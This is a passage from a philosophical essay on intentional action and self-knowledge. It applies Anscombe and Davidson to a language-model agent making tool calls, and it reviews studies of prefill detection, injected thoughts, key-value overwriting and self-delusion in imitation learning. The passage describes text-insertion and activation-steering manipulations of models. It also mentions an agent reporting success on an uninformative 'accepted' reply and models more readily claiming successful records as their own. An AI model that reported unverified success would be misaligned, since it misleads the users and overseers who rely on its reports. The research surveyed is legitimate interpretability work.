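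A defender of Anscombe could deny that knowledge requires safety. Shepherd and Carter reply that making an exception for knowledge of one's own actions would be arbitrary, and that dropping the requirement for all knowledge would have significant drawbacks. The denial would not help much with Pujols anyway, because even someone with no theory of safety would hesitate to say that a batter knows he is getting a hit when he is wrong about this two times out of three.

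Other philosophers had already separated intentional action from knowledge on similar grounds, but with rarer cases. In Juan Piñeros Glasscock's example, Sisyphus mops a floor with water that gradually gets dirtier. At first he is cleaning the floor and knows it, but by the end he is only spreading dirt. At some moment in between, he is still cleaning intentionally but is so close to the change that his belief that he is cleaning is no longer safe. John Schwenkler also accepts exceptions to Anscombe's thesis, but says that constructing them takes some ingenuity. Shepherd and Carter think such exceptions are very common. One of their characters, Beth, often spills yolk when she tries to crack an egg cleanly, but sometimes she succeeds.

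### What the copier does know

Each of these people knows at least some of what they are doing. Small observes that the copier doubts whether he is making ten copies but knows that he is pressing firmly on the top sheet. Pujols knows that he is swinging the bat, and Beth knows that she is cracking an egg. Small suggests that a person can do one thing intentionally without knowing that she is doing it only if she does it *by* doing another thing that she knows she is doing.

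Davidson said something close to this. Right after the copier example in "Agency", he wrote that he thought an agent's action must be "known to him under some description". Hunter uses this remark to distinguish two theses, both stated in terms of belief. According to *Completeness*, a person who acts is aware of her action under every description under which it is intentional. According to *Singularity*, she is aware of it under at least one of those descriptions. The copier is a counterexample to Completeness, but Davidson accepted Singularity.

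Hunter adds that Anscombe can hardly have believed in Completeness either. In section 48 of *Intention*, she wrote that people often fail to achieve their ultimate aims, but that it is a rare exception for a man's performance "in its more immediate descriptions" not to be what he supposes. On Hunter's reading, Anscombe and Davidson largely agree. Hunter has a weaker case for the further claim that Davidson thought this awareness did not rest on observation. Davidson mentioned the idea in "Agency" without accepting or rejecting it, and Hunter has to argue mainly from his silence.

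Singularity is a much weaker thesis than the one Stathopoulos and Thompson set out to defend, and easier to believe, although people are sometimes wrong about even the more immediate descriptions of what they are doing. In *Slips, Thoughts and Actions*, Felix (2015) describes someone who means to add milk to her coffee but pours in juice. She can tell milk from juice, but has picked up the wrong container. Felix also cites an estimate by the linguist Michael Erard that people make one or two slips of the tongue in every thousand words. At about 15,000 words a day, that is fifteen to thirty slips, with at least 99.8 per cent of the words still as the speaker meant them. Such slips are not counterexamples to Anscombe, since someone who pours juice into her coffee by mistake does not do so intentionally. But until the woman notices, she is wrong about what she is doing even though she is right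 about what she is trying to do.

### The hand that works again

The copier is unsure whether he is making copies, but he knows that he is pressing. Kieran Setiya described a man whose hand was recently paralysed by an injury and who does not know that he has just recovered. He tries to clench his fist, with no confidence that it will close, and it closes. The copier makes copies by pressing, but this man does not clench his fist by doing something else, so clenching it is a basic action. If he does it intentionally, he does so without knowing that he is doing it. There is no more basic action of his that he does know about, so he knows only that he is trying.

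Small's first answer is that we might doubt whether the man clenches his fist intentionally. This is not very persuasive, since he meant to clench it and did so in the way people normally do. Small's second answer grants that the action is intentional but treats it as an exception that does not refute the rule, just as an albino raven does not refute the claim that ravens are black. The example works only because an injury has interrupted an ability that normally comes with awareness of its use. It does not follow that people could *generally* clench their fists without being aware of it, having to look each time, like spectators, to find out whether the hand had closed.

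I take this to be a good answer, but it is also a concession.

It gives up the claim that intentional actions always come with knowledge, even for basic actions, and keeps only the claim that they normally do. So a person can act intentionally while knowing only that he is trying, though probably nobody could always act that way.

The man with the recovered hand is the reverse of James's patient, who believed that he had moved when he had not. Both were right that they were trying. These cases do not show that trying is all anyone ever knows about without relying on the senses, because a healthy person may know more in this way than someone whose hand or confidence has failed him.

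### What non-philosophers say

Davidson and his critics all appeal to what seems clearly intentional, and several psychologists and philosophers have tested whether other people agree. In *Intentional Action Without Knowledge*, Vekony, Mele and Rose (2020) gave non-specialists short stories about skilled and habitual actions. In various scenarios, a majority judged that the agent was intentionally doing something without knowing or being aware that he was doing it. Some philosophers had thought this barely conceivable. Christopher Olsen, whom Vekony and colleagues quote, wrote in 1969 that one "cannot not know" what one is doing intentionally.

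The results for habitual action may be less damaging than they look. Stathopoulos notes that people can be aware of something, such as their own name or the size of their feet, without thinking about it. Participants who read that someone was not aware of what he was doing may have understood only that he was not thinking about it. The results for skilled action are harder to explain this way.

Defenders of Anscombe could also say that they mean "intentionally" in a stricter sense than the everyday one. There may well be such a sense, since Kirley needs one to say that nobody wins a jackpot intentionally. But they would have to explain it without mentioning the agent's knowledge of what she is doing, or their thesis would be true merely by definition.

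Other experiments suggest that knowledge matters in a different way. *Epistemic Luck, Knowledge-How, and Intentional Action* (Pavese, Henne and Beddor 2023) studies cases of *epistemic luck*, in which someone's belief is true only by accident. For instance, a person might learn the right way to open a safe from a manual that is correct only because of a misprint. The paper reports that this kind of luck seems to undermine both the agent's knowledge of how to do the thing and the judgement that she does it intentionally. This is compatible with what Vekony and colleagues found, because an agent may need to know *how* to do something in order to do it intentionally without having to know *that* she is doing it. That is roughly Kirley's position, and it also fits the dancer and the batter.

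### The copier and the ten servers

The software agent that calls "replicate" to store ledger.csv on ten servers is in much the same position as the copier. If the copier makes ten copies, he does so by pressing on a sheet of paper, and if the agent makes them, it does so by writing a call. In both cases the result depends on things that happen out of sight. The nearest counterpart to the copier's knowledge that he is pressing hard would be the agent's knowledge that it is writing a call for ten copies.

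Whether the agent resembles the Mundane or the Desperate Copier depends on what it would do next. If it would list the copies and request any that were missing, it is making ten copies from the first call onwards, even if only three exist so far. If it would instead report success as soon as it read "accepted", it has in effect given itself one chance. The answer may also depend on the harness, since one that stops after a single call makes the agent a Desperate Copier even if the model would have continued.

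The copier can also press harder if he is worried about the bottom sheet. The agent cannot write "10" more forcefully, and once its call is correct, it cannot improve the call to make success more likely. That makes it less like Pujols, whose hits come from his own control of the bat. But someone who presses the button for a lift cannot do it more skilfully either, and she still calls the lift intentionally. If the agent knows what "replicate" does and the tool usually works, ten copies would not be a fluke, even if the agent doubted that it would succeed.

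The copier and the agent differ most clearly when they check their results. The copier lifts the sheets and looks. He might miscount, or the light might be poor, but he has the copies themselves in front of him. He can also take out the good ones before he writes again, so a second attempt will not give him more than he wants. If the agent repeated its call, it might end up with twenty copies, so it needs to find out how many there are before trying again.

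Unless the user tells it, the agent can find out whether the copies were made only by making another call, perhaps to a tool that lists copies. The reply is again text from a program. If that program reads the queue of copying jobs rather than the disks, it may list ten copies when none exist. The agent would then have tried to check, but would be as unsure whether the check had succeeded as it was about the copying. James's patient discovered his mistake by opening his eyes, but an agent whose call gets no reply cannot look for itself and can only write another call.

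## Can a language model know it is making a call without reading the call back?

Even when the software agent cannot tell whether its copies exist, it can usually say correctly that it has just written a call for ten of them. But by then the call is part of the context, so a correct answer is not evidence that the model knows what it wrote without reading it back.

### Ruling out rereading

If we ask a woman writing a cheque in the dark what she is writing, her answer cannot come from looking at the paper. We cannot test a language model this way, because each token it emits becomes input for the next step. Deleting the tool call from the context would normally also delete everything the model had computed while writing it.

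Many tests of whether models recognise their own work let them do so by reading it. In one task from *AwarenessBench* (2026), a collection of tests of language models' cognitive abilities, a model sees a text by a person and a text of its own and has to say which is which. *AwarenessBench* compares this to a painter recognising, even after a long time, that a picture is hers and not Van Gogh's. But it acknowledges that the model has to rely on regularities in its writing and not on recall, and a critic who knew the painter's work could identify her pictures in the same way.

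Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, gave models a harder task using *prefills*, pieces of text that someone else places in a model's turn as if the model had written them. The researchers asked models to choose between everyday alternatives, such as independent and blockbuster games, and kept only the questions that a model answered the same way in seven different wordings. They then inserted text arguing for one of the options and asked the model whether all its earlier text was its own. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9 to 35 per cent of the prefills that opposed its usual choice, depending on how the researchers inserted them, and never disowned text it had written. Anthropic's models detected the inserted reasoning much more often when a different model had reworded it, so they were evidently relying at least partly on style, which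 any reader could also use.

Even correct answers about a model's internal states can come from reading the input text. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined an experiment in which models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. A simple classifier that received only the input words, as represented before the network's first layer, did at least as well as the models. When Singh and colleagues broke the connection between the labels and the meaning of the words, the models did little better than they would have by always guessing the more common label.

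A better test keeps the text the same, down to the last token, and changes the internal states that preceded it. If the model's answer to a question about the text changes too, the answer did not come from the text alone. Let y be the text, h the earlier states, h′ the altered states and r the answer. If the model only rereads, then

P(r | y, h) = P(r | y, h′).

This *fixed-text test* is possible because researchers can change the numbers a network stores as it processes text without changing the text. At each position, the network stores lists of numbers, called *keys* and *values*, that it can use at every later position. They preserve some of what the network computed before it wrote a word, including any plan to write that word.

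This test could not show that a model knows its whole call without reading it. In the running example, the sampler's draw determines whether the call asks for ten copies or one, and the states before the draw are the same in either case. Those states may contain a plan to write "10", but the network has no information about which token was drawn until that token arrives as input. So without reading the call, a model could know at most what it was about to write.

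The same network computes the same states from the same tokens, apart from small numerical differences. If someone else typed the call exactly as the model would have written it, the stored states would be the same as if the model had written it, so the model could not tell from them who the author was. It might still be able to tell whether a text agrees or conflicts with its plan.

### A word the model did not choose

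Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, ran a version of the fixed-text test on Anthropic's Claude models. He showed a model a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asked what word came to mind. He inserted a random word, such as "bread", in place of the model's own answer, then asked whether it had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Models typically apologised and said it was an accident.

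Lindsey then repeated the exchange, but added a pattern representing bread to the model's activations at the tokens of the sentence, before the inserted word. He had found this pattern by recording the activations for the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for 100 other words. The text was the same, and the model still had not chosen the word, but Claude Opus 4.1 now accepted "bread" as intentional and made up a reason for it. It then found the reason odd and backed away from it, though Lindsey did not count this as an apology.

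Lindsey tested nine Claude models on 50 pairs of a sentence and an inserted word. Adding the pattern for the inserted word reduced apologies most in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the most capable of the nine, and many of the others showed a smaller effect. He compared these reductions with the effect of adding the pattern for another random word, so a general disturbance of the network does not alone explain them. In Opus 4.1, adding the inserted word's pattern after the word, during the question about whether it was an accident, had no similar effect.

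So a model's answer to "Did you mean to say that?" can depend on states that preceded the word. Lindsey suggests that the model might either work out now what it would have said about the sentence or consult the prediction it made at the time. He thinks the results favour the second explanation, at least for the Opus models.

However, the pattern for bread was on the tokens of the sentence, so it may have changed what the sentence seemed to be about, as if the crooked painting were a picture of a loaf. "Bread" would then be a natural reply even for a model that had not planned to say it. Lindsey checked that the models could still copy out the sentence word for word, which rules out a simple misreading. But a person can copy a sentence correctly and still have the wrong associations with it. The experiment therefore shows that the answer depends on earlier states, but it is weaker evidence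 that those states are an intention.

It also shows how such an answer can be wrong. With the pattern in place, the model claims as its own a word that someone else inserted into its response, much like William James's patient, who tried to raise his hand and was wrongly sure he had raised it.

### How a model responds to its own text

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for signs of self-recognition that do not require the model to say anything. They measured the *entropy* of the model's predictions, which is low when one token is almost certain and high when many are plausible. If p is the probability of each possible next token, the entropy is

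H = −Σ p ln p,

measured in units called nats. If "10" has a probability of 0.97, "1" has 0.02 and a single other token has the remaining 0.01, H is about 0.15 nats. For two equally probable tokens, it is 0.69.

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own replies and 1.74 on ordinary web pages. But chat replies differ from web pages in many ways besides their author, so G. and Lindsey had five chat models answer the same 20 questions and measured each model's entropy as it processed all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on those of any other model, even when all five wrote as pirates or as scientists. The base version of Llama did not have lower entropy on its chat version's answers than on the other models' answers.

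Size and training both mattered. The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and grew to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion. To study training, G. and Lindsey used OLMo-3, a model with 32 billion parameters whose developers have published versions from successive stages:

- The base version showed no difference between its own text and other text.
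- After *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers, entropy was lower on its own text, but only when that text appeared in the assistant's turn. Elsewhere it was higher.
- After *direct preference optimisation*, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, entropy was lower on its own text in every format.
- Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers widened the gap further.

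The effect's early appearance is surprising because in the first two of these training methods the model does not learn from text it has just produced. The effect therefore cannot require practice in writing and seeing the consequences.

Part of the explanation is *surprise*, defined as S = −ln P(t) for a token t. In the running example, "10" has a surprise of 0.03 nats and "1" has a surprise of 3.91. G. and Lindsey added single tokens to a text and compared the entropy before the token, H, with the entropy after it, H′. The relation was approximately

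(H′ − H) / H ≈ a (S − H) / H + β.

When a is positive, a token that is more surprising than expected raises the next entropy, and a less surprising one lowers it. The value of a was similar in chats and on web pages. In the chat format, β was strongly negative, so entropy fell even after a token exactly as surprising as expected. The researchers also found a pattern of activations that tracked surprise. When they strengthened it without changing the text, entropy rose.

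A model's own text is usually predictable to it, so the entropy of its predictions stays low as it writes. G. and Lindsey call this implicit recognition and interpret it as a shift from simulating a character to acting as one. But the text differs between the authors being compared, and a model can register a token as unexpected only after receiving it as input. If the sampler drew "1" in the running example, the network would have a signal that the call had departed from its prediction only after reading the "1" back. A speaker may similarly catch a slip of the tongue by hearing it.

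### Overwriting a stored topic

G. and Lindsey also gave models open requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". Across 50 attempts at each request, the chat model mostly chose the same few topics, while the base model's choices varied much more. The chat model seems to settle on a topic before producing its first token. When the researchers made its answer begin "Haggis is", its entropy was higher after the open request than after a request to describe haggis. The same was true in all eight subjects they tried, and the base model showed the reverse.

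They then asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for an explicit verdict. They told it there was an even chance that researchers had written the beginning of its answer. It had to answer the question, examine its answer, and end by stating whether the beginning was a prefill. To apply the fixed-text test, G. and Lindsey replaced the keys and values stored for the user's request with those from a different request. They could do this after the answer was complete, so its text and stored states did not change.

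In one version, the model answered an open request. The researchers then replaced the stored states for that request with those for a request about a particular topic, such as haggis. If the model had written about another food, its answer now conflicted with the stored topic. In all eight subjects, there was at least one point where this replacement made the model wrongly conclude that its answer began with a prefill.

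The other version began with a real prefill. In the five subjects where short prefills reliably aroused suspicion, the model gave the correct verdict a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. When the researchers overwrote the stored states to agree with the prefill, that probability fell below 0.01 in four subjects and to 0.16 in the fifth, chemical elements. So the model's verdict changed even though the words in its context stayed the same.

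This result is more direct than the change in entropy, but it isn't entirely clear what the researchers overwrote. The states stored for a request contain both the request and any topic chosen in response. By replacing all of them, G. and Lindsey may have made the model process its answer as if the user had asked about haggis. Anyone who thought the question was about haggis would be suspicious of an answer about pizza, even without knowing what the writer had planned. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change only the chosen topic and check that the model could still repeat the request correctly.

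The explicit verdict was also independent of surprise. G. and Lindsey separated the effect of the replacement into a part within the patterns for surprise and entropy and a part outside them. The part within those patterns left the verdict unchanged, while the part outside them reproduced the whole effect. A model can therefore respond differently to its own text through one mechanism and report that the text is its own through another. The replacement worked even when the researchers made it just before the model examined its answer, so the model seems to make the comparison only when it needs a verdict.

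### Noticing that something is wrong

In another experiment, which other researchers have since repeated, Lindsey told models that he might inject a "thought" into their activations and asked whether they detected one. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models claimed to detect a thought.

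Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated this with 821 concepts in two large open models. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B detected between 3.6 and 53.9 per cent of injections, and Llama 3.1 405B between 4.3 and 31.7 per cent. Neither reported an injection when there was none. But the models were much worse at naming the concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8 per cent were "apple". Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21.3 per cent.

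If the models had partial access to the injected concept, their wrong guesses should be related to it, such as "cake" for bread. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual, but not what it is. As further support, they found that Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into its answer, while correct ones came after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. When the researchers stopped the injection before the answer began, detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the right concept much less often if the injection had been in a later layer. The model seems not to recognise the concept at the start, and the continuing injection seems to push it towards the right word as it answers.

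Tests of this detection need careful controls. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection as to say that it had received one. Even at one of the better layers, in 29 per cent of trials an injection led it to claim that it felt as if it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than this at the same layer, so Lederman and Mahowald think some genuine detection remains.

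Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found the same division between detecting and naming, and traced the two abilities largely to different parts of the network. The base version of Google's Gemma 3 claimed to detect an injection in roughly 40 per cent of trials, whether or not there was one. The chat version made no false claims but detected only 10.8 per cent of moderate injections. When the researchers removed the pattern of activations associated with refusing requests, detection rose to 63.8 per cent and false claims to 7.3 per cent. In a later version of OLMo, reliable detection first appeared with preference optimisation, one training stage later than the first signs of implicit recognition in G. and Lindsey's study.

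Singh and colleagues doubt that even the successful cases show knowledge of internal states. They added trials in which a prompt pushed the model towards a concept but nobody altered its activations. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when instructed to distinguish the two situations. The models may therefore be detecting that something is unusual, whatever its source. Singh and colleagues could not test Lindsey's Claude models, which are not available outside Anthropic, so Opus 4.1 might do better.

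These results concern injected thoughts and do not automatically apply to the case of the inserted word. In that case, the pattern for "bread" had an effect that the pattern for a random word did not, so the content must have mattered. The tasks also differ. Comparing a word with a plan may be easier than saying what the plan was, just as someone may hear that a pianist has played a wrong note without being able to sing the right one.

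But the agent needs more than an alarm that sounds when something is wrong. When it writes a call for ten copies as planned, nothing sets off the alarm. Anscombe's writer at the blackboard can say, when all goes well, that she is writing "I am a fool". An agent with only an alarm that does not indicate what it is writing could at most say that it had not noticed anything odd.

### Is consulting a plan a kind of observation?

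Suppose an agent reports its call by consulting states from before it wrote the call. A follower of Anscombe could object that the agent is still observing, but is now observing a plan instead of a text. If the detective in her example looked at the shopper's list, he would learn what the man meant to buy, but he would learn it by observation, just as he learned what was in the basket. The same would be true if the list were inside the detective's own head.

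Some theories treat self-knowledge as a kind of finding out. Singh and colleagues mention David Armstrong's view that the mind scans its own states with an inner sense, and Peter Carruthers's view that people infer their own states much as they infer other people's. If a model's reports worked in either way, they would not be practical knowledge in Anscombe's sense, even if they passed the fixed-text test, because that test rules out rereading the text but not every kind of observation.

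The objection is convincing for the verdicts in G. and Lindsey's experiment. The model compared its answer with the stored topic only after finishing the answer, so the comparison didn't guide anything it wrote there. The model seems to have made the comparison only because someone had asked for a verdict. The apologies for "bread" also came afterwards, and were for a word the model never wrote.

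Still, using a stored state cannot always count as observing it. The network uses stored states at every step, even to finish a word. If this were observation, a person who remembers the beginning of her sentence as she ends it would be observing herself too. Singh and colleagues make a similar point for a different purpose: nobody thinks a model is introspecting when it uses its internal states to judge whether a review is favourable.

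The shopper also reads his list, and may even have to look at it before he can say what he is going to buy. He still differs from the detective, who uses the list only as evidence about what someone will do. The shopper puts butter in the basket *because* butter is on the list. So the objection depends on what the agent's stored plan does. If the plan produces the call and the agent's report also expresses that plan, the agent is like the shopper. If one state produces the call and a separate mechanism inspects that state when someone asks, the agent is more like the detective.

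The evidence is mixed. In G. and Lindsey's experiments, a topic apparently settled before the first token shapes the answer, and states stored before the answer also affect the verdict. We would expect this if a single plan shaped both the answer and the verdict, though that inference is in doubt because the researchers may have replaced the question as well. But Lindsey found that the two kinds of report he studied were sensitive to different layers. Injected thoughts were easiest to detect about two thirds of the way through Opus 4.1, while the effect on the inserted word peaked slightly past the middle. He suspects that several narrow mechanisms are involved. This is evidence against an inner sense that surveys everything in the network, but it also does not suggest an agent whose knowledge and action have a common source.

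An agent with practical knowledge should also be ready to correct what departs from her intention. Wang and colleagues looked for both recognition and correction after a prefill. Opus 4.5 showed only one of the two in 32 to 40 per cent of trials, depending on how they inserted the text. In 28 per cent of the trials where they inserted a complete earlier reply, the model returned to its usual preference without identifying the text as foreign. In 28 per cent of those where they wrote the beginning of its answer, it said that the text was not its own but followed it anyway. Some of the corrections may only show that the model considered the question again and reached its usual answer.

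On this evidence, the explicit reports are more like the detective's knowledge than the shopper's. An experiment could support the opposite conclusion by changing the model's plan before it writes and showing that its action and its later report change together. The fixed-text test would still be needed to show that the report did not come from reading the new action. Someone who accepts Schwenkler's view that practical knowledge may rest on perception would ask for less, perhaps only that the agent would notice a wrong number and correct it.

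### From chat to tool calls

The experiments that altered internal states all dealt with ordinary conversation, not tool calls. G. and Lindsey note that an agent's context mixes its own text with tool outputs and documents written by others, and they say they do not know how self-recognition works under those conditions. No published experiment seems to apply the fixed-text test to a tool call.

The closest evidence comes from trials in which Wang and colleagues gave models records of AI software repairs, which contain many tool calls, and asked whether the assistant's turns were their own. Claude Opus 4.5 did well on these repair records but was close to chance on ordinary chats, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did the opposite. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini were more likely to claim a record as their own if the repair had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned almost everything, including most of its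 own successful work.

Some of the apparent recognition came from hidden tags that the software had added to GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded the records. Opus 4.5 mentioned these tags as a reason for its answer, and the results changed substantially when the researchers removed them. The researchers did not alter the models' internal states, so even a perfect score would have left open whether the models were doing anything but reading.

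In a fixed-text test of the running example, the user would have to leave the number of copies to the agent, perhaps by asking for "enough copies to be safe". If the user asked for ten, any reader could tell from the request that a call for three was wrong. After the agent had written a call for ten, the researchers would change its stored plan to three, check that it could still repeat the request, and ask whether it had meant to write "10". They would have to ask before the tool returned anything, because a reply that mentioned ten copies, or simply reported success, could influence the answer.

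A model may work out a call's arguments as it writes, so there may also be no earlier plan for the number of copies for experimenters to change. If so, the agent might know without reading that it was about to call "replicate", but still have to read the call to learn how many copies it had asked for.

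## How does an agent find out what its call has done?

An agent can know that it has called "replicate" without knowing whether any copies exist. Until a reply arrives, its only evidence is the call itself, and it can easily infer too much from it. If a colleague who knew the servers well had typed the same call, the agent could infer that there was probably room for ten copies, since she would have checked. It cannot infer this from a call that it wrote without checking. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) showed that a model that has only learned to predict what experts do will make the inference anyway, a mistake the paper calls a *self-delusion*.

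### The prize and the frog

Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. Let Θ be the number of the prize box, which is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and let A be the number of the box that someone opens. An expert who knows Θ always opens the prize box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and what she found, but the records leave out Θ.

As a predictor, the model does well. Before the expert chooses, it gives each box a probability of ½. Once she has opened box 1, it can work out where the prize is:

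P(Θ = 1 | A = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

The 1 and the 0 are the probabilities that she would open box 1 if the prize were in box 1 or in box 2. The model therefore predicts that she will find the prize:

P(prize | A = 1) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1.

This is correct, because she never finds the frog.

Now suppose the model chooses the box. It has no access to Θ, so it samples a box from its own prediction, for example box 1. If it then treats this choice as it treated the expert's, the same calculation gives the prize probability 1. The result would be the same for box 2, but the model will find the frog half the time.

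The calculation goes wrong because the expert's choice depended on where the prize was and the model's did not. A choice of the second kind is an *intervention*: whoever makes it sets the variable herself, so its value is no evidence about what would normally have caused it. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain the idea with a lawn sprinkler that people run for longer at some times of year than at others. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can infer something about the season. Someone who turns it on herself cannot, although the pavement gets just as slippery. The usual notation for an intervention is do(A = 1), and it removes the link from Θ to A:

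P(Θ = 1 | do(A = 1)) = P(Θ = 1) = ½

P(prize | do(A = 1)) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½.

An intervention is still evidence about whatever it causes. Ortega and colleagues point out that if someone waited for the choice and then always put the prize in the chosen box, opening box 1 would show that the prize was there. So an agent needs to know what causes what before it can tell which conclusions its own action supports.

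The same mistake is possible with the ten servers. Suppose they have room for ten copies on four days out of five. Suppose also that the agent learned from the records of human operators who checked for room and called "replicate" only when there was enough, but didn't record the check. In the records, ten copies follow every call. If the agent calls the tool on a random day and treats its call like one of theirs, it will be certain of ten copies when the right probability is 0.8. The call makes the copies more likely because it helps to cause them, but it doesn't make room for them.

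Over a longer series of choices, a self-delusion can reinforce itself. Ortega and colleagues simulated an agent playing five slot machines, one of which paid out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The agent imitated an expert who chose the best machine in 60 per cent of rounds. An agent that treated its past choices as evidence settled on the wrong machine in two of three twenty-round runs, because each choice made it more confident that an expert would choose the same machine again. An agent that treated its choices as interventions tried more machines at first and was mostly playing the best one by the end of all three runs. Three runs are only an illustration of this mechanism.

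To avoid the mistake, an agent has to track which parts of its history are its own actions. Ortega and colleagues compare this with the hypothesis that the brain sends its sensory system a copy of each motor command so that it does not mistake the body's own movements for something happening to it. This might be why people cannot tickle themselves. A language model receives the same token whether the model or a user wrote it, so Ortega and colleagues recommend treating the two cases as different symbols.

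### Do later agents still make the mistake?

A larger model trained on more of the same data would have the same problem, because the records would still lack the expert's private knowledge. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example for language models. A model that has no information about who wrote a research paper guesses "Maxwell". In its training text, people who named an author usually knew who it was, so once the guess becomes part of the model's input, the model treats it as evidence and writes confidently about Maxwell's paper.

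They argue that training a model on the results of its own actions removes the delusion, and they tested this with a small network that opened padlocks. Each padlock had fifteen switches. The correct setting of the first ten never changed, but that of the last five varied from game to game, and only the experts in the training records knew it. The network learned the first ten and had to guess the rest, but it still predicted that the padlock would open, as it always had for the experts. One measure of the gap between the network's predictions and the truth was 1.39. After further training on its own games, including the failures, the measure fell to 0.18. Its success rate rose only from 16 to 17 per cent, so it had mainly learned that its guesses were likely to fail.

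Another remedy is to ask the expert what she would do in the situations the agent has got itself into. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) describes this approach, which works only if the expert is still available.

Today's agents get a lot of training on their own outputs, so they should suffer less from self-delusion than a pure predictor does. Some indirect evidence suggests that such training changes how a model processes its own text. G. and Lindsey gave a chat model conversations in the same format, in which the assistant's turns were either its own or another model's. The activation directions that tracked surprise and uncertainty were almost unrelated in the two cases. This is roughly what we would expect from a network that distinguishes acting from observing, but it does not show that the network uses the difference correctly.

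Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested a related effect more directly in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They had models keep a running total over many turns, and replaced some of the models' earlier answers with wrong ones. The more wrong answers there were in a model's history, the more new mistakes it made at turn 100. This happened with larger models too, but not with Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training may have made the models less likely to continue the pattern in front of them. The software also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped.

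One could describe this in similar terms to the prize-or-frog mistake, although here the models had everything they needed to add correctly. If past errors are evidence about what kind of writer is producing the text, a model that conditions on them will predict more errors. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that an earlier wrong turn could also mislead recent commercial models on problems they had been confident about, though to different degrees. Accuracy on a problem without the wrong turn hardly predicted accuracy with it for GPT-4.1 (correlation 0.13), but was a much better predictor for Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.73).

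Ortega and colleagues expect self-delusion to have a negligible effect when observations reveal enough about the hidden facts. If the model with the two boxes could look inside before choosing, for example, conditioning and intervening would give the same prediction. An agent that calls tools gets these observations mostly from the tools' replies.

### What is a reply worth?

A reply is evidence of an effect to the extent that it is likelier if the effect occurred than if it did not. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is the case divided by the probability that it is not:

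odds after the reply = odds before × P(reply | effect) / P(reply | no effect).

The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*. A ratio of 1 means that the reply leaves everything as it was.

| Returned observation | Example | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Result | A fresh listing of the disks that shows ten copies | Far above 1 |
| Error | A message that the disks are full | Usually far below 1 |
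| Acknowledgement | "accepted", sent before the copying starts | 1 |
| Timeout | A note that no reply came within thirty seconds | Usually below 1 |
| Silence | An empty reply | Depends on whether failures produce a message |

These kinds are only a rough guide. If an agent repeats a request to create a folder, the error "folder already exists" is good evidence that the first attempt worked. An error can also arrive after nine of the ten copies are in place. Silence varies most in what it indicates. Many commands for managing files print nothing when they succeed and a message when they fail, so an empty reply from one of them suggests that it worked, as long as the harness would have passed on an error message.

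Take the ten copies first. Suppose the request has arrived, each copy succeeds with probability 0.98, and the copies succeed or fail independently. Then all ten exist with probability

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.817.

On average 9.8 copies will exist, but a report that there are ten will be false about 18 times in a hundred. The tool replies "accepted" whether or not all the copies succeed, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability that all ten exist is still 0.817 after the reply. That figure assumes that the servers fail independently. If they shared a power supply and could only fail together, the probability would be 0.98, and "accepted" would not change that either.

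Timeouts are more informative than they seem. Consider a different tool that writes a single file and succeeds with probability 0.95. It times out in 2 per cent of the cases where the write succeeds and in 60 per cent of those where it fails. In 10,000 calls there will be 9,500 successes, 190 of which time out, and 500 failures, 300 of which time out. So the probability that the file exists after a timeout is

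190 / (190 + 300) ≈ 0.39.

Before the timeout, the agent put the probability that the file would be there at 0.95. Now it should think the file is probably missing, but it should not treat the timeout as a failure, because the file is there in about two out of five such cases. If the tool had been equally likely to time out after a success or a failure, the probability would have stayed at 0.95.

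The agent can now make a second call to look for the file. Suppose this *read-back* gives the right answer 99 per cent of the time, whether or not the file exists. Of the 190 files that exist, it will find about 188. Of the 300 that do not, it will wrongly report 3 as present. If the read-back shows the file, the probability that it exists is therefore

188.1 / (188.1 + 3) ≈ 0.98.

If the read-back shows the file, the agent ends up slightly more confident than it was before anything went wrong. If it does not, the probability falls below 0.01.

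### Trying again

Instead of checking, the agent could repeat the write. Whether this is a good idea depends on what the repeat does if the first attempt worked. Programmers call an operation *idempotent* if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a thermostat to 20 degrees is idempotent, but turning it up by two degrees is not. Writing a file with a given name and content is usually idempotent. If the agent repeats such a write after the timeout, and the second attempt again succeeds with probability 0.95, the file is missing only if both attempts failed. The probability of that is about 0.61 × 0.05, or 0.03, so the file exists with probability 0.97.

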